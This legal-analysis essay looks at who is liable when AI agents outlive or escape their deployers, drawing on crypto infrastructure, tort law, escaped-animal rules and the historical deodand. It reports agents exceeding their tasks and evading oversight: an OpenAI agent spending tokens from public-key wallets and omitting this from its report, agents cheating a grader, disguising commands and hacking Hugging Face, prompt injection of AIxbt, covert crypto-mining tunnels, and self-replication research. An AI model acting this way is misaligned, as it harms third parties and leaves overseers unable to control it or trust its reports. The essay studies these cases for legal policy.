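# Legal Liability for AI Agents That Outlive or Escape Their Deployers

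## How an AI agent can end up with no one in charge

Legal liability for ownerless AI agents is the question of who pays when AI software does damage and no identifiable person owns or can control it. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary words and works towards it by itself, for example by searching the web, running code, sending messages, or buying and selling. Its deployer is the person or company that sets it running and can at first direct or stop it. While the deployer is alive, solvent and easy to find, a victim's lawyer knows whom to pursue first. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that raises money, pays its own server bills and is still running years after its owner's death. When it causes harm, the usual search for a responsible person finds nobody.

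Where no deployer can be held liable, legal writers and computer scientists have proposed turning to the software's makers, the agent's own money, a new owner, a trustee, a company around the agent, or a system of registration and insurance. They have also proposed treating the agent itself as a legal person, which means the law would let it own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. How well any of these works depends a good deal on how the agent holds money and where it runs.

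### Money, servers and code that nobody can change

A cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each keep in full. The entries are listed by address, without names. Each address has a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who has it sign transfers out of that address. The network does not check who is signing, so a program with the key can spend just as a person can. Governments police ordinary money through banks, which must know their customers and can freeze accounts. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point out that a blockchain has no such central point of control. Control is possible only through the exchanges that turn crypto into dollars and the companies that keep keys for their customers. Payments also cannot be reversed. Marino and Juels mention an agent named Lobstar Wilde that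 tried to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000.

Whether a company can freeze an agent's crypto depends on which kind the agent holds. Agents mostly deal in stablecoins, tokens that an issuer aims to keep at the value of a dollar. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) explains that agents use them because they need predictable prices. The company that issues a stablecoin can build in the ability to freeze it. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main dollar tokens, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a network of university research groups. Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has no issuer that could freeze it.

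Large language models need far more computing power than a blockchain offers, so the agent itself runs on a server, typically rented from a hosting company by the hour or the month. Some hosts accept crypto, and a payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents directly in stablecoins. An agent that earns more than its rent can keep running indefinitely without anyone renewing the rental for it.

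Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically whenever someone sends them a transaction. A smart contract can hold a balance and pay it out under its own rules, for instance when a buyer confirms a delivery. Its author may have included a way to pause or alter it, as stablecoin issuers do. Otherwise the code is immutable, and nobody, including its author, can change or remove it. The famous legal example is Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the trail of crypto payments.

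A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group or fund that uses smart contracts to carry out some or all of its rules. Members typically vote with tokens, and if a proposal passes, the contract moves the money. Allen and colleagues note that DAOs have run protocols worth billions of dollars and that many members never vote. A DAO can also launch an agent, as ai16z did with a trading agent in 2024. If the members of such a DAO drift away, the DAO still exists on the blockchain, but too few voters may remain to switch the agent off.

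### Four routes to an ownerless agent

The deployer may die or, if it is a company, dissolve, and the agent may keep running. An heir may have a good legal claim to the agent but cannot control it without knowing it exists and having the key.

A deployer can also give up control on purpose, sometimes for respectable reasons. People who put money into an agent's fund, for example, do not want its creator to take the private key. The usual safeguard is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or tamper with. If the key exists only there, the deployer cannot use it either. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run agents on such hardware. The essay *ode to tunnel vision* quotes a passage, drawing on 2025 work by Hu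 and colleagues, about "self-sovereign" agents that hold their own keys from launch and operate "free from human control". The passage traces them back to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet that appeared in June 2024. A less respectable reason to give up control is that a deployer who expects trouble might want no connection with the agent. Wu regards agents that anonymous developers launch on decentralized infrastructure as an unresolved case for regulators.

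A deployer can also lose control of an agent without meaning to. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an internal OpenAI model assigned to get a crypto trading app working on a test network. The model needed tokens to pay the network's fees and could not get free ones, so it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases (in effect, passwords) were public. It spent tokens from one of them without permission and left this out of its final report. This happened on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI did not find out until September 25, a long time for a deployer not to know what its agent has spent. The agent was not ownerless, since it stayed in OpenAI's possession throughout, and the tokens were nearly worthless. Attackers can also take control of an agent. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, which sent about $100,000 in ether to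 someone who had slipped commands into its input. Such incidents usually leave a deployer to sue. They produce an ownerless agent only if nobody can trace the agent to its deployer, or if the deployer is gone by then.

Finally, an agent may copy itself or create another one. Allen and colleagues wrote that models could already copy themselves on a single machine, but that copying to outside machines "remains out of reach", partly because models struggled with the identity checks involved. A few months later, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study from October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication process in simplified tests. A much smaller model, with nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.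 Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match the stronger ones by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. The result could be a program that spreads across off-brand TV boxes and smart ovens, perhaps doubling only every few days, with no central way to switch it off. A copy on a hijacked device would not need to rent computing power, so it would avoid the identity checks that held earlier models back.

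A program that an agent creates need not be a copy of the agent. Marino and Juels imagine an agent, told to grow its holdings however it sees fit, that launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if someone found the server and unplugged the agent, the contract would keep taking victims' money.

### How real the problem is

Allen and colleagues call the extreme case an Unstoppable Autonomous Agent, which nobody can shut down and which may also have a crypto wallet, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might deploy one to be unstoppable, or an ordinary service agent might escape and replicate. The researchers consider it an open question how to detect and stop such an agent on infrastructure where no single party has the power to intervene. They also see a legal gap, because financial regulation of crypto depends on identifying an operator, and if no human directs an agent's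 transactions, it is unclear whom regulators could act against.

The same survey's chapter on misconceptions rejects the claim, common among sellers of "agentic wallets", that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet adds to neither. It gives the agent automation, meaning that it can pay without a human approving each payment, but whoever runs the server can still turn it off. This is consistent with the warning, because an unstoppable agent needs both money that nobody can block and a place to run that nobody can reach, and the wallet is much easier to provide.

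The AI agents launched so far fall short of their marketing. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study by researchers at IC3, the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital and elsewhere, surveyed more than 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects, narrowed them to 1,035 trading or investment agents, and examined ten closely. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money. Even where an agent's address was public, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether software or a person had initiated the trades, because a blockchain doesn't record that. Truth Terminal, the supposed pioneer of self-sovereignty, posted about its trades but gave no address where outsiders could check them. Every agent in the sample had an identifiable team or DAO behind it.

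Yu and colleagues also followed the treasuries of eleven agents. These still showed more than $30 million in unrealized gains, while the 925,323 people and firms holding the agents' tokens had together lost $191.7 million. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) calls this the most systematic audit of the field to date, but objects that it measures a market in tokens rather than how well agents trade. The data stop in November 2025, and the ElizaOS team's remark to the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight may no longer be true. The finding that the agents had identifiable operators is about people, so better models alone would not change it.

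In late November, Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, imagined a fully ownerless agent in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*. It moves funds into a wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. "No AI system like this has yet been documented," Lopez writes, but no current technology would prevent it. By contrast, the agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. Lopez campaigns on the problem of ownerless agents and would have good reason to mention a real example, so the statement is some evidence that none had been documented. It is weaker evidence that none exists, because, as Marino and Juels observe, pseudonymous addresses can make it hard to tell an agent's activity from a human's, and no one would have reason to look for an ownerless agent that traded quietly and harmed nobody.

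In the near-cases from the second half of 2026, the agents all still have owners. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents of a company called iLands, all seeking paid work. One of them, "Yun", wrote that its budget "drains with every action" and that its service had had no orders in 26 days. So agents that must earn money to keep running exist, but iLands is there to answer for them. Trading agents are also becoming an ordinary consumer product. In August the exchange Binance began to let agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts without built-in loss limits, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026). People die and small companies fold every day, so the disappearance of an owner, which requires no escape or self-replication, may well be the first of the four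 routes to produce a lawsuit.

### What the victim would need

Suppose a programmer sets up a company and is its sole owner, director and employee. The company launches a trading agent on a rented server. The agent uses a model that anyone can download, so there is no model provider account to close. Then the founder dies. Nobody files the company's annual reports, and the state eventually dissolves it. The only surviving copy of the private key is on the server, and the agent keeps trading. It holds $2 million in a stablecoin and $1 million in ether. If the server costs $1,000 a month, the stablecoin alone will cover the rent for more than 160 years.

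The agent then breaks into a hospital's network and takes over its machines to get cheap computing power. There is some precedent for this. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba caught an agent opening covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had told it to do. The hospital's systems fail, and repairs and cancelled treatment cost it $10 million.

Leibo and colleagues call what is missing here "addressability". An entity is addressable if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of what it does. For a lawsuit, it helps to divide this further into five things the hospital needs.

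1. A defendant. Courts hear claims against legal persons, and under present law the agent is not one. The founder is dead and the company no longer exists. Her estate is a candidate, though it was the company that deployed the agent, and the harm came after her death.
2. A way to serve notice. A defendant must normally receive the claim and have a chance to answer it. The hospital may be able to find a blockchain address and a server. It can send messages to both, but there may be no human at the other end to read them.
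3. A rule that attaches responsibility. There has to be some legal ground, such as carelessness or ownership, on which this defendant must pay for this harm. The model's maker is easy to find and may be rich, but the hospital would still have to show why it should answer for an agent that a stranger built and launched.
4. Assets within reach. A defendant with too few of them to pay the damages is judgment-proof, and winning against it is worth little. The agent's whole $3 million would cover 30 percent of the loss. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze $2 million of that. The ether moves only with the private key.
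5. A way to stop the activity. Damages pay for what has already happened, and the agent may still be inside the hospital's network. The hosting company can switch the server off, provided that someone works out which company it is and that it operates where a court order has force. If the agent has copied itself elsewhere by then, switching off one server will not be enough.

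## Holding the makers and deployers liable

Because the agent cannot be a defendant, the hospital's lawyers would look for a person or company that made, launched or used it. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing blame for what AI systems do, explains that current law treats an AI system as property with no duties of its own.

Many lawyers also think things should stay this way. It would be unfair if someone who ran a trading agent for profit could leave a stranger with the losses. Developers and deployers can also do far more than the victim to prevent harm. A developer can test a model before release and a deployer can cap an agent's spending, while a hospital can do little about an agent it has never heard of. Making developers and deployers pay for the damage gives them a reason to take such steps early, which is the main point of Axios' *Making companies liable could rein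 in runaway AI*. It is much less clear that a penalty would influence the agent. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), argues that AI can act intelligently but "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Large developers, at least, also have the money to pay.

Companies have already tried to avoid liability by shifting responsibility to their software. In 2024 Air Canada unsuccessfully argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, call the argument predictable and warn against encouraging it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that attributing an AI's acts to the humans behind it achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood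 without requiring anyone to decide whether the AI is conscious.

### Four kinds of claim

To prove negligence, or carelessness, the hospital would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person would have done, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Agents make this harder. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes their decisions as "neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foreseeable". But the defendant need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events. If an agent with hacking skills and internet access hacks somebody, a court may well find that foreseeable enough. The victim also doesn't always have to know what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

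Once a deployer can no longer direct or stop the agent, there is no later conduct to criticize, so the hospital has to find fault in how someone built the agent, launched it or let it escape. If those actions were reasonable at the time, nobody was negligent, however much harm the agent does ten years later.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof of carelessness. American law has not settled whether software counts as a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a release from Hawley's office. The defect normally has to exist when the product leaves the manufacturer. That requirement suits a car with bad brakes better than a general-purpose model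 that a stranger downloads, retrains and connects to a crypto wallet. The maker can argue that the model worked as intended and the stranger created the danger.

Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the test as control over how the work is done, not only over the result. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. If a human assistant had done this, the employer might well have to pay. But the rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and software has no duties to breach, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover software.

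The deployer of a runaway agent lacks control over it. Kolt (2026), who applies agency law to AI, doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. An employer isn't liable when an employee goes off on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834, and the deployer of an escaped agent would surely make the same argument. The deployer's death makes liability even harder to establish, because under ordinary agency law a person's death ends their agent's authority to act for them.

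Strict liability requires no fault. A company that blasts rock with explosives has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful it was. Loss of control weakens a victim's claim least under this rule, because it doesn't matter how the danger got loose. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on September 30. Without a statute, strict liability is unlikely. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't impose it on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, and there is no settled standard for reasonable AI safety practice.

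### Escaped animals

The closest old precedent for property that acts by itself and gets away from its owner is the wild animal. The keeper of a lion is strictly liable for the physical harm it does, even if it was securely fenced in. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, the keeper remains liable after an escape unless the animal is native to the area and has returned to its natural state. So the keeper of a lion that escapes in Ohio stays liable for it, but someone who kept a local deer isn't liable for what it does after it has returned to the wild.

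If courts treated AI agents like lions, a deployer could not defend itself by arguing that it had lost control of the agent. The rule would also cover deployers who give up the private key on purpose, since releasing an agent deliberately is no better than letting it escape through carelessness.

The traditional rule is milder for dogs and other domestic animals. The owner is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal is dangerous, for instance because it has already bitten someone. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), technology lawyer Elimu Kajunju makes a similar argument about AI. The first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know they could, Kajunju argues, but no company can say that after a second, third and fourth incident. This goes further than the rule for dogs, because one company's incident would serve as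 a warning about every company's agents. That is closer to the rule for lions, which the law treats as dangerous whatever the individual animal has done.

The comparison helps less with ownerless agents. Animal law holds the keeper liable, and a zoo that bred a lion and sold it years ago is no longer its keeper. The company that released the model is in the same position. A lion also eventually dies and cannot copy itself, which limits what its keeper can owe. It is unclear how the exception for native animals that return to their natural state would apply to software, such as an agent that pays for its own hosting on the open internet. Even when a keeper remains liable after an escape, suing is only worthwhile if the keeper is still alive or has left assets.

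### Rules written with AI in mind

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The act creates no new ground for suing, and it does not help plaintiffs find a defendant.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems. It makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that come from learning after deployment, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out. The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to produce. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

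The directive would still leave several gaps where an agent has no owner. A producer is generally not liable for a defect that arises later from something outside its control, and a defect in a model on a stranger's server could easily arise that way. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Claims usually expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but the trading agent can pay its rent for 160 years. Only human beings can claim, so the hospital could not, though a patient injured by the breakdown might. Where the liable parties are insolvent or have ceased to exist, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a special scheme. A companion directive on AI liability would have made it easier to prove fault, but the European Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025.

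The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal hacking law in the United States. To convict under it, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and usually nobody at an AI company has told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute to charge a company over its agent's hacking.

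Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026 to fill this gap. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. It is much easier for a victim to prove that a developer should have known than to prove intent. The day before the announcement, Hawley described a case very like the hospital's, in which an AI product crashes an emergency room, and said, "It's the people who made it who should be responsible," according to Roll Call. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) reports that a House proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties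 to sue AI developers. Passage is far from certain, since President Trump and many Republicans have urged Congress to hold back on regulation so that the US can compete with China.

### The Hugging Face hack

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given flaw to break into software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI working out what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that should have worked in isolation. Some had tasks that were mistakenly impossible to complete. They began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and in under a week about 1,200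 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat the automated grader.

On July 11 about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the grader worked. Agents joined even though they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent successfully disguised its commands. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to the software it shipped.

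Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it or who was operating the agent, according to Elcomsoft, a digital forensics company. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI added in its technical report that the main model involved was an internal research prototype never intended for release.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed the safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when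 Hugging Face told it of the attack. Bonta also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The two legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither depends on showing that a human at OpenAI meant to hack anyone. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the risky practices. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards. The allegations are still untested, and METR's investigation does not settle them because it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for fixing the problem, both of which bear on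 whether the company was careless.

Even so, this is roughly how liability for makers and deployers should work. OpenAI can receive and answer a complaint, it has assets, and a judge can order it to change its testing. According to Johnson, Ohm told senators that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the hack would produce something like a confession. That substitution is possible because OpenAI exists. In an essay introduced on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard call the incident unusual because the model's creator was also its user, so nobody had to divide the blame between the two. It also helped that OpenAI came forward. If the operator had died before July, Hugging Face might never have learned more than it knew on July 16.

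### When the deployer is dead, dissolved or unknown

If the person responsible has died, a victim can claim against the estate, meaning the property that person left. The founder in the example ran the agent through a company, and shareholders do not normally owe a company's debts. She could still be liable for her own negligence, for instance in launching an agent that nobody else could switch off. The time limits are short because heirs need to know what they can keep. California generally allows one year from the death, even for claims that have not yet arisen. For claims that arise after the death, the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that a number of states have adopted, allows at least four months from the date the claim arises. So if the agent attacks the hospital two years after the founder's death, the hospital is too late to claim in California. In a state with the model rule it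 has at least four months, but the heirs may already have spent the money.

The company is a better target than it looks. State law generally lets people sue a dissolved corporation for some years for whatever it still owns, and recover from shareholders what it paid out to them when it closed. California allows up to four years from dissolution and Delaware three. In *In re Krafft-Murphy* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge can appoint a receiver, someone who takes charge of leftover property, even after the three years if the company still has any. If the agent's wallet belonged to the trading company, that $3 million is property the company never distributed.

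Someone who buys a business's assets does not usually take on its liabilities. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to assume them, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is just the old company under a new name, or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors. The trading business continues after the founder's death, with the same money on the same server, but no one has bought it. Unless someone acquires the agent, perhaps under an old property rule such as accession, there is no successor to hold liable.

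An anonymous deployer may still be alive and able to pay damages. A claimant in California can sue unnamed "Does", as Bonta did in the suit against OpenAI, and then subpoena hosting companies and crypto exchanges to identify them. Prosecutors have found the developers behind crypto services that supposedly ran themselves, but this approach can work only if a person left records that can be traced.

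The developer of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, may be a famous company that has no idea who is using it. 葉 notes that users can remove such a model's safety limits, and that running it on their own hardware makes oversight harder. One could therefore argue that releasing it was careless. But more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they help defenders and make AI more transparent. A court that found this persuasive would hesitate to call the release negligent. If developers had to pay for everything that strangers did with their models, few could afford to release any. Cowen and Pearson add that someone may have retrained the model or merged it with another developer's, so that it isn't obvious whose model caused the harm.

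### Rajagopalan's three categories

In an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Rajagopalan sorts deployments into three categories by who is identifiable. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known. In the third, there is no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests each category against agency law, product liability, negligence, strict liability and enterprise liability, which makes a business bear the losses that its activities typically cause. All five fail in the third category, at different points but for the same reason, which is that nobody is there to bear the responsibility.

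A reform that moves the standard from intent to negligence, or from negligence to strict liability, helps only victims who have a defendant to sue. Tougher rules might even push more agents into the third category by giving deployers a reason to hide. Rajagopalan would instead have the law ensure in advance that a responsible human is on record, through six layers that run from registration to suspension.

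Anyone can find out who deployed the trading agent and who made its model, so it does not quite fit her third category. Cowen and Pearson's term "untethered" fits it better. They apply it to any agent whose actions nobody can trace, in a "meaningful or actionable way", to a legally accountable person or institution. Their examples include a deployer who dies and a shell company with a formal owner but no means of paying. *The Multi-Agent Systems Report*, discussed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), leaves the question of agents that have outlived their principals to scholars and lawmakers.

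### Whom the hospital could sue

Suppose the agent attacks the hospital two years after the founder's death and one year after the state dissolved her company. The hospital probably can't recover from her estate. It can still sue the company and argue that the company was negligent in launching an agent with internet access and no second person able to stop it. In a California court, AB 316 would bar the defense that the agent acted autonomously. Most likely nobody would answer the suit, and the court could enter a default judgment.

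If the company owned the wallet, the hospital could then ask for an order against the stablecoin's issuer. That might recover $2 million, a fifth of the loss, before legal fees. A receiver would also have a legal right to the $1 million in ether, but could not move it without the private key.

The hospital would need to recover the other $8 million from the model's maker. It would have to prove that releasing the model was careless and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the attack, even though the founder could have removed them. The Hawley-Murphy bill might help the hospital, because the maker of a capable model probably should know that the model can hack. But the founder's company built the agent, and a court might decide that the company, not the model's maker, was its "developer".

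The hosting company also still exists and is solvent. Lior told Axios that companies that host models may deserve a share of the liability when their own choices contribute to the harm. Before the attack, the host may have had no reason to suspect this customer. Once the hospital has shown the host what the server is doing, leaving it on would be a choice. The hospital could then sue the host for any later damage, but could not recover the $10 million it had already lost.

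## The deodand, a forfeiture of the object that killed

To win against the founder's company or the model's maker, the hospital has to connect the harm to a person. By contrast, from at least the 1270s until 1846, English law let the Crown claim an object that had caused a death, or its value in money, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. The object could be a horse that trampled someone or a ship from which a sailor fell. Lawyers called such an object a deodand, from the Latin *deo dandum*, "to be given to God". An agent that has lost its owner may still hold money, and a few writers on robots and algorithms have suggested reviving the deodand.

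### How a jury made a deodand

When someone died suddenly, the coroner assembled a jury of local men to decide how the person had died. The coroner was a local official who kept records of such cases for the king's judges. If the jurors concluded that an animal or object had caused the death, they could name it as a deodand and put a price on it. The sheriff or another official then had to account for that sum. In principle, the king's almoner, who handled royal charity, spent it on pious causes. The owner usually kept the object and paid the price, though Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* notes that sources disagree on whether owners had a right to choose this. In one London case, William Bonefaunt died after falling from the top of a stair, and the jury priced the stair at sixpence.

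An English jury in a deodand case did not have to decide whether a stair or a horse that had killed someone was guilty, and the horse could go on pulling its owner's cart. Courts on the Continent, however, sometimes prosecuted animals. *Governing “Things”* (Wilson, 2024) quotes a French judge who sentenced a pig to hang in 1494 for killing a baby.

One fairly firm rule among medieval lawyers was that the object had to be moving when it caused the death. The rule mattered a great deal to owners. When a mill killed a man in Buckinghamshire in 1377, the jury declared only the moving part forfeit, at three shillings, and the miller kept the rest. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, describes a man on a London wharf who was trying to untie a boat in 1378 when the manure heap under him collapsed and he fell into the Thames. The jury decided that the boat had not moved and blamed the bottom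 of the heap, which had no value worth taking. But juries could ignore the rule, as with Bonefaunt's stair, which obviously had not moved. Kirton-Darling agrees with the legal historian Anna Pervukhin that juries decided case by case and that legal writers then devised rules to make sense of the results.

Juries could also keep the forfeiture small. In 1386 a ten-year-old boy had an epileptic seizure aboard a ship and fell onto rocks. The jurors could have condemned the ship, but they chose the rocks, worth fourpence. More than four centuries later, according to Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020), a coach ran over an 80-year-old fiddler near Kendal, and the jury set a deodand of one shilling on the wheel. Occasionally the valuation looks too high. After a drunken seaman fell from a mast in 1336, jurors valued the rope he had been climbing down at ten shillings, more than the price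 of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they were punishing the shipmaster for failing to supervise his crew. If so, they were considering fault, which the procedure did not officially require.

The Crown often granted bishops and local lords the right to collect deodands, and some collectors were greedy. In 1313 a merchant's servant drowned with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt, and the bishop of Ely's officials declared the coins a deodand. The merchant had to petition the king to get them back. In 1281 the king gave a London friary a forfeited cart with its four horses and its load of wool and cheese, although the cheese is unlikely to have contributed to the death.

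Some deodand money reached bereaved families. In 1825 one London widow received a £50 deodand on the coach and horses that had run over her husband. Another received £10 for the cask of ginger that her husband was carrying when he fell down a hole. Families had no right to these grants, and nobody knows how common they were because coroners' records seldom show where the money went.

### The railways and the end of the deodand

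Deodands seem to have become rarer after the Middle Ages, or at least officials recorded fewer of them. Juries later began imposing them for railway deaths. The first recorded railway deodand, in April 1833, was £2 on one of the sand wagons that killed a girl named Jane Hazell. By 1840 juries had set deodands as high as £2,000.

On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western Railway train ran into a landslide in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The company had placed the third-class coaches close to the engine, ahead of heavy goods, which crushed them. Nine people died. Despite the coroner's reluctance, the jury attached "great blame" to the company and set a deodand of £1,000 (one history gives £1,100). *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would get £100 each, so the friends petitioned the local lord of the manor, a Mr Palmer. He replied in the newspaper that the money might not belong to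 him. The company's accounts show hospital payments for the injured, but Kirton-Darling reports no apparent payment to Palmer. There is no sign that the families received anything from the deodand.

Railway companies sent lawyers to inquests and challenged large awards in the Court of Queen's Bench, which struck several down on technical grounds. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, told the Commons about a £2,000 deodand against a company that had kept on an employee with a record of gross misconduct. Wakley had checked the wording with the Attorney-General beforehand, but the judges still struck down the deodand. He concluded that deodands were useless for making companies safer.

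Lord Campbell, who introduced the reform bills, had a different complaint, which was that people injured by a careless company could sue it, but if they died, the claim ended and their families got nothing. In August 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and, eight days later, Lord Campbell's Act gave families a right to sue for wrongful death. The railway companies, which had many supporters in Parliament, were glad to be rid of unpredictable juries. One member, Stuart Wortley, objected that poor families would lose a cheap remedy and might end up suing a railway employee with no money. He had a point about the cost, because families now had to prove negligence and financial loss in a formal court. One historian quoted by Kirton-Darling says that judges compensated them "rarely and begrudgingly", though railway companies complained that juries were too generous.

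Parliament thus replaced a rule that required neither fault nor a defendant with one that required both. That was a reasonable exchange for victims of railways, since a railway company is easy to find, but it would do much less for victims of something that has no owner.

### Noxal surrender

Under the Twelve Tables, a Roman code from about 450 BC, an owner whose animal did damage could either pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. Owners had the same choice when a slave committed a wrong such as theft. Handing over the animal or slave, which lawyers call noxal surrender, capped the owner's loss at its value. Liability also moved with the animal or slave, so if an owner sold a slave who had stolen, the victim's claim was against the buyer. If the slave died before the victim sued, the claim generally ended.

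Wilson quotes the passage on animals in Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook. The legal action it describes applied only when an animal behaved contrary to its nature, as when a normally quiet horse kicked someone. If a bear escaped and then did damage, the victim could not use this action against the former owner, because ownership had ended with the escape. This rule, the reverse of the American one for escaped lions, would favor a deployer whose agent had escaped.

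Leibo and colleagues draw on another Roman device, the *peculium*, a fund that an owner could let a slave use for business. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. These were rules for managing slave owners' losses. The law let an owner hand a slave, a human being, to someone who quite possibly wanted revenge, and for centuries it let fathers surrender their children in the same way. A lawyer can borrow the cap on liability for software, but the Roman rule is no evidence of a fair way to treat anyone who can suffer. It also assumed an owner who could choose between paying and surrendering the slave.

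### What the deodand was for

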